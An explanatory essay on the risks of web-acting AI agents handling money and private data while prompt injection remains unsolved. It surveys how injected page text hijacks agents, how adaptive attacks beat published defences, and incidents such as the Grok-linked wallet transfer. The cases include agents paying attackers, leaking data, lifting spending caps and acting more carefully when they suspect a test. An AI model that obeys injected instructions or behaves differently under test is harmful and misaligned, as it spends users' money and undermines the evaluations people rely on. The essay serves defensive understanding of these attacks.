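# Should AI agents that act on the web move money or handle private data while prompt injection is unsolved?

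## What does a web-acting agent do, and how can a web page give it orders?

A web-acting agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, filling in forms, sending messages, and sometimes paying. It is built around a large language model, a program that predicts text. Ordinary software feeds pages to the model and carries out the actions it selects. Most people encounter these agents in a browser. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) names the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, along with Claude in Chrome, as possible targets of attack. OpenAI has also built an agent into its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

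A specific reason for caution is that strangers write most of the web, and some of them can write text aimed at the agent. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. A paragraph on a web page can do this because of how the agent works.

### The loop

The agent receives a request, reads a page, chooses one action, and reads the resulting page. It repeats this until it reports back to the user or runs out of steps. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent of this kind to test on fraudulent websites. At each step, their software gave the model a screenshot of the visible part of the page, the page's address, and a flat list of the elements on it (buttons, text boxes, paragraphs), each with its text and an identifier. The model could click, type, select, scroll, open an address, or finish by writing to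 the user. It could take up to 60 actions per task, but the average was only 2.6 to 3.5, depending on the model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write the same loop as a formula. Let $x$ be the user's request, $o_t$ the page that the agent observes at step $t$, and $a_t$ the action it then takes. The agent $\mathcal{A}$ computes each action from the whole history up to that point:

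$$h_t = \{x, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t\}, \qquad a_t = \mathcal{A}(h_t).$$

The request is one item in that list. Every $o$ in it came from the web.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* describes a typical agent in which the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the retrieved pages into a single sequence, and the model applies the same learned function to all of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model only predicts the next token and that nothing inside it sorts tokens into instructions and data.

 

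Older software does separate commands from data. A database engine can receive a command and its values through separate channels, so that a value never runs as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points to a similar rule in operating systems, which keep executable memory separate from writable memory. Agent developers try to imitate this by putting markers around a page's text and instructing the model to treat everything between them as information only. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such markers as useful engineering but not as a hard security boundary. The markers are tokens too, and the model has only a trained tendency to respect them. That tendency may be strong, but David C doubts that it can ever become a guarantee.

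### Who gets to write in the history

Untrusted content is any text or image that someone other than the user or the developer could have created. For a shopping agent, this includes the seller's description, customer reviews and product photographs. For an agent that reads email, it includes nearly every message.

Injection is direct when the attacker's text arrives through the user's own input, and indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads while doing its job. The indirect form matters most for web-acting agents, because the user has done nothing wrong and may never see the text. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this an authority mismatch, because the outside source has no legitimate authority to direct the agent but its text still influences what the agent does. In David C's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it,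 and the model may do so.

The attacker needs very little access. Wang and colleagues let the indirect attackers in their tests edit only what an ordinary reviewer or seller can edit in an online shop, and note that a plainly worded instruction in a review can be enough. Fortune (2025) also described commands that are invisible to human readers but that an AI system reads along with the rest of the page.

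### A deputy with someone else's keys

Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at the timesharing company Tymshare. The operators let the compiler write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

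The compiler's code worked as its programmers intended, but the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who had licensed it, and could not keep the two apart. A confused deputy is a program that has some authority and is led to use it by someone who lacks it. Hardy's solution was to tie each permission to the file it was for. An agent's model has no such tie between a sentence in its history and the authority of whoever wrote it, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

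A browser agent has unusual power to act for a user because it can use the accounts the user is logged in to. When a user logs in to a shop, the shop's server stores an identifying record called a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with every later request. The server checks the cookie but cannot tell whether a person or a program is operating the browser. An agent in that browser therefore has access to the user's logged-in sessions, including saved cards, the mailbox and order history.

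OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) warns that a successful attack could in principle do anything the user can, such as forwarding private email, sending money or deleting files. In a demonstration, OpenAI's automated attacker planted a message in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the message and instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI used the finding to harden Atlas.

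Users can give the agent less access. Zenity Labs considers injection far less damaging when Atlas only reads a page than when its agent mode controls the browser. Atlas also has a logged-out mode, in which the agent acts without the user's credentials. OpenAI's security chief, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, thought logged-in mode most appropriate for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". A logged-out agent can compare prices but can't reorder from the user's account, which is often what the user wanted it to do.

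### The cheapest printer ink

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest black ink for her printer and order it. She is logged in to a large marketplace, which stores her card details, address and past orders.

The agent searches the marketplace, reads the offers and opens the cheapest. The seller's description gives the cartridge number and the price. Below them is a paragraph addressed to shopping agents, written in white letters on a white background. All of this text enters the agent's history. Nothing has gone wrong yet, since an agent has to read product descriptions to shop. But the model must now choose its next action from a history that contains both the user's request and the seller's paragraph. The paragraph has no effect if the model keeps to the request, compares prices and fills the basket. If the model follows the paragraph instead, the agent has been hijacked, meaning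 that it carries out an attacker's instructions with the user's permissions.

The attacker's paragraph might tell the agent to pay for the order on a page outside the marketplace. The agent opens the page, enters the card details saved in the browser, and confirms the payment, which goes to a stranger. This is money movement, which includes any action that transfers value or commits the user to pay, whether by purchase, bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

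Or the attacker might use the paragraph to ask for the delivery address and recent orders, supposedly to check that the cartridge fits. The agent opens the order page, copies what it finds and pastes it into a message to the seller. This is data egress, which means data leaving the user's control by any route. Egress alone doesn't indicate an attack, because a shop needs an address to ship ink. Egress caused by an attacker is called exfiltration. The agent in this example holds private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta.

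The user may notice neither. Each step was a click or typed text from a customer with a valid session, and the agent can still order the ink and truthfully report that it did. Wang and colleagues call this pattern stealthy parasitism. In their simulated shop, attacks aimed at the user succeeded in roughly half of the runs and left the shopping task largely intact. The agents ran on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, so the rate is dated. The pattern probably still holds, because the ink can arrive on time even if the agent has also sent the user's address elsewhere.

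### Three causes of a bad payment

A user can also lose money without any injection. The cheap listing might contain no hidden paragraph, only a false claim that the ink is in stock at half price, from a shop that never ships anything. This is deception, because the agent that buys the ink is still following its user's request but is relying on false information.

Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, each with a warning sign before the final step, and gave agents running on six current models everyday requests to carry out on them. Depending on the model, the agents completed the scam in 11% to 35% of runs. They went ahead with 28% of the scams that involved a payment and 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. In 220 of the 492 runs in which the agent completed the scam, it had mentioned a specific risk beforehand. One agent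 questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner that, according to the website, would not count towards the rental, and then paid it. Agents that proceeded despite a concern usually cited the user's request as their reason.

The same models identified 97% of the scam sites when the researchers asked them outright, so they could mostly recognise fraud. Adding a one-sentence warning to the request cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points in the three models Wu and colleagues tried it on. The rates should be read with some care, because several of the six models come from their makers' cheaper lines and the study had no human comparison. On the other hand, many real scams show no warning sign until the order fails to arrive.

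An agent can also make a mistake without anyone misleading it, such as ordering colour ink or a cartridge for a different printer. Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks in which the model had to find out a customer's requirements and then buy correctly or decline to buy. The models failed 42.8% of runs, and 54% of those failures (about 23% of all runs) ended in a purchase. Some of these purchases may have suited the customer by luck, because Visa also failed models that didn't uncover every requirement. Visa, which sells services for AI shopping, has not yet extended the test to checkout and payment, so its results measure bad buying decisions rather than money lost.

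Injection and deception can be hard to tell apart. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents order food from restaurants' agents, tested them separately, with fake awards and invented reviews in some runs and injected instructions in others. Yet the stronger of its two injections combined a supposed emergency instruction with false reports about competing restaurants. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation fraudsters use on people. In one case from 2025, an email written to look like routine office business claimed that the assistant was authorised to submit an employee's details to an outside system, and the attack worked in half of the tests.

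Authority is the workable dividing line between injection and ordinary false information. A false price changes what the agent believes about the ink, but the agent is still following the user's request. A false claim that the user has approved something changes what the agent is trying to do. It counts as injection even when it is worded as a statement of fact, because only the user can give that approval. Some cases will remain arguable.

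The distinction matters because fixing one cause can leave the others in place. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would end injection, but it wouldn't stop the shop that never ships, because the agent would still have to use the shop's price and stock data. The possible damage also differs. A mistake usually costs the price of the wrong cartridge, while a scam costs what the user meant to spend plus any fees the agent accepts along the way. An injection lets a stranger choose any action the logged-in browser can take.

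## In what sense is prompt injection unsolved, and how often do attacks succeed now?

Prompt injection is unsolved in the sense that no developer has found a way to guarantee that a language model will ignore instructions in untrusted content. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the task and how hard the attacker tried.

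### What the structural argument shows

David C bases his argument on a comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a surname. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, largely because developers learned to send commands and data through the separate channels that databases provide. Developers who do this don't need to predict what an attacker will type.

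Language models have no separate channels for instructions and data, and David C regards training, markers and attack detectors as attempts to impose that separation. He concludes that prompt injection may never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection was, and that organisations should plan for the risk that remains after all defences are in place. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model.

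The argument is about guarantees, and a little notation shows how far it reaches. Let $s(p)$ be the probability that an agent carries out an attacker's goal after reading a page with text $p$. A fix like the one for databases would make

$$s(p) = 0 \quad \text{for every possible } p.$$

A test, by contrast, estimates the average of $s(p)$ over the texts that the testers happened to try. If David C is right, nobody can establish the equation for a current language model. But his argument doesn't imply that the average must stay high, because a model with the architecture he describes could still resist almost everything that people write. Even so, a low average is less reassuring than it sounds, because attackers look for a $p$ that makes $s(p)$ large.

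OpenAI came to much the same view of its own browser agent two weeks after David C's post. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees (ones that hold on every run, by construction) hard to give. This concession is fairly good evidence because a company has little commercial reason to make it about a product it is promoting. OpenAI expects to work on injection for years and to keep reducing the risk in practice.

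### How attackers get around defences

For some time, published results looked much better than this. Researchers would propose a defence, test it against a standard list of known attacks, and report that almost none succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew about them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences were against prompt injection and two were against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model.

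Their attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker revises the attack against the particular defence it faces. The attacker writes some candidate texts, runs them against the defended model, scores how close each one came to succeeding, and uses the best to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues automated this in several ways. In one, a language model suggested changes to the text and a genetic algorithm kept the promising variants. In another, they used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model, rewarding it for attacks that worked. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. The attack success rate passed 90% for most of the 12 defences, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

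The simplest defences only change the wording of the input. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the model still follows it. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time. The automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and contestants found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's own task required. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the model carries out the attacker's task as part of fulfilling that request.

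Developers can train the model itself to resist attacks by showing it many examples and rewarding it for ignoring them. They can also train it to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything on a page. But the model has to work out a sentence's rank from the text it is given. In most of their attempts against trained defences, Nasr and colleagues' attacking model succeeded by imitating the developer's instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against one trained defence, MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues' search raised that rate to 96%.

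A detector is a separate model that scans the content and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and their search got past three more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the texts that got through resembled ordinary office notices about policies and procedures. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block many real notices. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks using few resources.

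MELON, a more sophisticated defence, runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task on the second run. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, MELON treats the action as coming from the page rather than the user. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases without any knowledge of how the defence worked. With that knowledge, the rate rose to 95%, because the attacker could write text that took effect only when the model was not summarising.

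These results are strong evidence that testing against a fixed list of attacks is unreliable, but much weaker evidence about how often attacks on a real shopping agent would succeed. The researchers used a lot of computing power and chose not to measure how hard each defence was to break. Against the detectors, the search also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which someone posting a fake product listing wouldn't normally see. The models are also old by now. Still, a 1% success rate against a fixed list shouldn't reassure anyone, given how quickly it rose to 95%. Automated attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. On a subset of cases where Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human contestants, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively broke every case.

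### A guard trained against adaptive attackers

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed the detector in *WARD* with this criticism in mind. WARD is a small guard model that reads the page's code and a screenshot at each step of the agent's work and flags pages that contain an injection. Cao and colleagues first trained it on about 177,000 examples from real and simulated websites.

Any such guard also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can add a passage aimed at the guard, such as a fake verdict that the page is harmless. On one benchmark, such passages cut the share of malicious pages that one version of WARD caught to 17%. After Cao and colleagues trained it to resist them, it caught all the malicious pages, even when the passages differed from those in its training. In the last stage, they set an attacking model against the guard, gave it a record of what had worked and what had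 failed, and retrained the guard on the attacks that got past it.

When the attacker had five tries at each page, as in training, almost no attacks succeeded. With ten tries, at least one attack succeeded on between 3.12% and 5.62% of pages. Cao and colleagues also tested WARD with PIArena, an outside framework that generates adaptive attacks on text tasks such as question answering and summarising. About 3% of those attacks succeeded against WARD, compared with 92% against PromptGuard, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues had broken. WARD raised false alarms on roughly 0.25% of harmless steps, compared with 13% for an earlier web agent guard, a rate that would make a browser agent close to unusable.

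This is real progress and answers part of the criticism, because WARD faced attackers that adapted to it. Some doubt remains, because the attackers' success rate rose from almost nothing to several per cent when their tries doubled, and a determined attacker would make far more than ten. Both adaptive attackers were automated, and the people who built the guard also ran the tests. Most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* also looked nearly perfect at that stage.

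### Measured rates for recent models

Developers report some injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, has published by far the most. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic had tested four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing), while OpenAI had published a single score for one setting, against known attacks. Google had published nothing on injection for its Gemini 3 models. The figures below are therefore all for Claude. They can't be assumed to apply to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4, and a company shouldn't be judged more harshly for publishing its failures.

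Some of the numbers come from Anthropic's own tests and others from benchmarks by Gray Swan, a security firm. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and reports rates as high as 92% for competing models. Anthropic tested the same model in its browser extension. VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.6 from its system card of February 2026. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, the rates come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and the conditions from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which lists browser use under tests against adaptive attackers and includes safeguards by default. A dash marks an unknown condition.

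| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Adaptive? | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | – | – | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | yes | off / on | 8.0% / 1.4% of attacks |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 | – | off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | – | off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | – | – | 5.5% |
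| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | – | – | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | – | yes | on by default | 0% |

For Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covers. Anthropic ran its agent tests in coding and computer use without the extra safeguards it uses in production. But Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

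How often attacks succeed depends on the setting as well as the model. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, but when it operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An agent that acts on the web by clicking around a screen is closer to the second case. Buyers who hear that a model "resists prompt injection" should ask which setting that claim refers to.

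The units differ too. Anthropic's 1.4% for the browser is a share of the attacks that the model encountered, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. In principle, that average could mean that attacks succeeded every time in one or two environments in a hundred and never in the rest, or that they succeeded once in nearly all of them, a difference that would matter a great deal to a user.

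The zero for Opus 5 is the most encouraging number in the table, but it has a margin of error. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that Opus 5 will meet, a result of zero would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The scenarios aren't a random sample, because Anthropic's testers wrote them and real attackers will write others.

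A newer reason for caution about all such tests is that models sometimes suspect they are being tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and both voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the test will understate how often attacks succeed in real use.

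### What one per cent means over many attempts

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Anthropic's browser rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

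With $q = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this gives $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, or 63%. The attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again 63%. An attacker who can retry with almost no effort or expense can offset a tenfold improvement in the defence by trying ten times as often.

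An attempt here means an encounter with injected text, and most pages contain none. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in a thousand contains an injection and that 1% of those injections work. An agent that reads 10,000 pages would then have roughly a 10% chance of being hijacked at least once. Nobody knows the real proportion of malicious pages, but it would probably rise if agents began to handle a lot of money.

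The table shows that repeated attempts succeed less often than independent ones would. On Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time within ten tries and 99% of the time within a hundred, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. The gap is even wider for Opus 4.6 using a computer without safeguards, where 200 attempts were about as likely to succeed as eight independent ones.

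This is probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. A task that resists the first 50 attempts will probably resist the next 50, while a weak one falls early and adds nothing to the total afterwards. With a first-attempt success rate of 1%, 100 attempts per task succeed on 63% of tasks if all are equally weak, but on only 1% if the attack always works on one task in a hundred and never on the others. So when the attacker merely repeats the same attack, the formula gives an upper limit on the success rate.

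An attacker who learns from failed attempts becomes more likely to succeed with each new one. That is how the attack success rate against the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested rose from 1% to above 95%. A single-attempt rate therefore can't establish whether a model will withstand a persistent attacker. Tests that allow 100 or 200 adaptive attempts are more useful.

Millions of people may run the same model, so an attack that works on one user's agent is more likely to work on another's. An attacker can subscribe to the same agent, practise on it privately, and publish only a page that works. When another user's agent opens that page, the attack may be far more likely to succeed than any benchmark average suggests.

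Suppose 100,000 agents running the same model read one malicious product listing. If a 1% success rate means that the attack has an independent 1% chance of working on each agent, it would hit about 1,000 users, almost regardless of which text the attacker chose. If the 1% means instead that one text in a hundred works on nearly every agent, most listings would harm nobody and a few would hit almost all 100,000 users. The average number of victims is the same in both cases, but an insurer or a bank would much prefer the first. Real attacks fall somewhere between the two, because users' requests and browsing histories differ and the model's output is partly random.

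Sharing a model also helps defenders, because an attack that works on everyone is likely to be noticed and one update can protect every user. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed actions in a system's logs can give an early warning. This works best when attackers have to practise on the developer's servers, and less well when the model is openly released, since they can run it on their own computers.

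### The case for optimism

Attack success rates in Anthropic's tests are clearly falling. On Gray Swan's 15-attempt benchmark, the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to 2.0% for Opus 5, released in July. In the browser, improved safeguards cut the rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 10.8% to 1.9% without changing the model. Comparisons across benchmarks are less reliable because the attacks and the number of attempts differ. Still, a user who relied only on figures from late 2025 would overestimate the risk from the best models a year later.

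*The Attacker Moves Second* also offers a reason to think that resistance can be trained. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training on a fixed collection of attacks failed quickly, but training that searched for new attacks at every round produced meaningful robustness. That robustness covered the kinds of attack the training had searched for. WARD's final stage follows this pattern on a small scale.

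OpenAI does this on a larger scale. It used reinforcement learning to train the automated attacker behind the resignation-letter demonstration. The attacker drafts an injection, and a simulator returns a full record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted. The attacker revises and retests the injection several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI says the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against those attacks, and had sent one to every Atlas user by December 2025.

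OpenAI has some advantages over outside attackers. They can't see the agent's private reasoning, and few can match the company's computing power. If OpenAI finds most attacks first, an outsider has to spend more to find one that still works, and the next update may block it. OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams is reasonable, since most people bank online even though they can still be defrauded.

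OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. The agent also learns to resist only the strategies that OpenAI's automated attacker finds, and the contestants in Nasr and colleagues' study broke cases that automated search had missed. Whether making attacks harder deters people depends on what a working attack is worth. If an injection took several weeks to develop instead of an afternoon, that would deter someone who wants to promote a product in an agent's search results, but it might not deter someone who could use one injected page to take payments from thousands of logged-in accounts before the developer notices.

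## What attacks on agents' money have been found, and what have they cost?

Attackers have published web pages with instructions for agents to pay them, and researchers have shown that some agents would pay. Confirmed losses are much rarer. The best-documented one is the transfer of $150,000 to $200,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok in May 2026. Most of the money was reportedly returned.

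A hostile page shows only that someone attempted an attack, a demonstration shows that the attack can work in the tester's set-up, and only a payment by a real victim shows a loss. Incident counts can obscure these differences. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry labelled as AI-generated in a public monitor of AI incidents, claims that two hostile websites caused financial losses. However, Zscaler, the security company that discovered the sites, reported no payments by agents outside its own test.

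### What the open web contains

Most injections on live pages seem to have nothing to do with theft. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold 2 to 3 billion web pages each, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Its Gemini model then judged whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and people checked the results. This filtering was necessary because most of the pages with such phrases were articles about prompt injection. (One security company's article on the subject even opens with a note asking AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.)

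The injections Google found were mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to keep AI agents away. It also found a small number that tried to steal data and some that tried to delete the reader's files, but thought most came from site owners who were experimenting or joking. Payment fraud isn't among its categories. The number of injections it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

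Google's search would have missed injections with unusual wording, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. The second gap matters because the attack on the Grok-linked wallet took place on X.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports about 15,300 confirmed injections across 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one for every 78,000. Most were hidden from human readers, and many were probably site owners' attempts to control how AI agents use their pages. But a shopping agent doesn't read pages at random. An attacker can push a page up the search results for whatever the agent is looking for, so the average across the web may be a poor estimate of the risk in a particular search.

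### Pages that ask for money

A few pages try to get agents to pay. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described hidden text that pushed agents to sign their users up for a paid "pro plan" (*Fooling AI Agents*). The text was part of the plan's description, so it may have been aggressive selling rather than theft. Unit 42 rates it as high severity, but it bases its ratings on what the attacker wanted, because defenders can rarely see whether an injection worked.

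A month later, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* analysed ten injections that the security company Forcepoint had found on live sites. One gave a PayPal link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and the steps for confirming the payment. Another directed agents to a donation page on the payment service Stripe. Sewani argues that the PayPal text is too specific to be a test and that its author meant agents to carry it out immediately.

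He may be right, but a prankster can also name an exact sum, and some of the other nine examples look like pranks. One was a request for a poem about corn, and another was an instruction to the model to keep repeating the word "cows". The PayPal text was in an HTML comment, a part of a page's code that browsers don't display. An agent that works from screenshots and a list of the page's elements, like the one Wu and colleagues built, would probably never receive it. Sewani reports no victim and no completed payment.

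Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes the attempt that looks most like a working business. The attackers built a fake documentation site for a Python library (a package of reusable code) and filled it with search terms so that an agent trying to fix a programming error would probably find it. They used text positioned off the screen to tell the agent that the error came from a missing licence key. The agent could buy the key for $3 by card, or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attackers' wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site produced a fake key. Zscaler traced the site to an account with ten code repositories, each linked to a similar website.

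The attackers presented the payment as a step in the user's task, which is also how one of the successful attacks on Prompt Sandwiching worked. An agent with permission to buy what it needs for a job could treat a $3 licence as a reasonable expense. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media he suspected the attackers kept the sums between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. The site also asked human developers for the same fee, and a low price would help persuade them too.

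Payments in ether are public, so Zscaler could look up what the attackers' wallet had received. The payments were larger than the site requested and possibly came from earlier scams, which suggests that no agent had paid the ether fee by then. Card payments leave no public record, so this check could not show whether any agent had paid by card.

Attackers have also tried social platforms. Blaze Media's *Scammers are now using AI chatbots for financial extortion* (2026) found text on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that told bots to send cryptocurrency to a particular wallet. Blaze Media reported no losses.

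### What researchers have made agents do

Zscaler tested the fake library site on an agent that could browse and make payments in an isolated environment with no real money. It told the agent to operate independently, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Four out of 26 is the share of models that paid, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Zscaler doesn't say how often it ran each model, and one that refused once might pay on another run. On the other hand, the tested agent had no spending limit and was told to decide for itself, which made it an easier target than a product that asks its user before paying. The four models that paid are also older than the best current ones. The test shows that text already on the web can get money out of some agents, but it doesn't measure what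 share of agents in use would pay.

The attackers' other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text described the copy as the official address. All 26 models rejected the copy when Zscaler also gave them the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy in one version of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another. Agents seem much harder to fool this way when they can check a page against a trusted address.

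Agents can do worse against attacks that researchers design themselves. A team from Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A spending cap is of little use if a hijacked agent can lift it. The result isn't directly comparable with Zscaler's, because Zscaler used text that real attackers had written and the academics tested different models.

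An assistant that can't make payments can still help a thief. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, April 2026) describes an attack on the assistant in the app of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme sent €0.02 to a customer's account and put a prompt injection in the transfer's description, which any sender can fill in. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description with the other records and displayed a false request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank.

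The assistant moved no money, and a thief would still have needed the customer to believe the message. But the message was very cheap to deliver, and it would have been much more convincing than an ordinary phishing email because it appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions.

Bunq's existing injection filters caught a crude version of the attack with high confidence but missed one that read like normal transaction data. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells security for AI agents and so benefits if banks conclude that filters aren't enough, but their result agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found about detectors. Bunq has since fixed the problem, and Blue41 helped check the fix. The case was a controlled demonstration that produced no success rate, and no real customer lost money.

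### The Grok wallet

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on X. Bankr is a service that lets people move and trade cryptocurrency by writing instructions to its bot, Bankrbot. On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot sent a stranger 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB from a wallet assigned to Grok.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* values the transfer at about $200,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* estimates about $174,000 at the time.

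The attacker reportedly posted a message in Morse code and got Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained a plain instruction to Bankrbot to send the tokens, and Bankrbot carried it out. CryptoSlate couldn't inspect the attacker's post because it had been deleted, so this account depends partly on other people's posts on X, but the transfer is recorded on a public ledger.

Bankrbot's failure was more serious than Grok's, because translating Morse code is an ordinary task for a chatbot. Bankrbot treated Grok's translation of a stranger's words as an order from the wallet's owner. This made it a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, except that the attacker reached it through another AI system.

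Several decisions about permissions made the theft possible. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet. Grok, which answers strangers in public, could therefore spend from its wallet by posting.

The wallet also held a Bankr membership token, which reportedly gave the agent wider powers to transfer funds. BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database report that the attacker sent the token to the wallet, while CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found it there. If the attacker did send it, a stranger was able to expand the agent's permissions by sending a token to its wallet.

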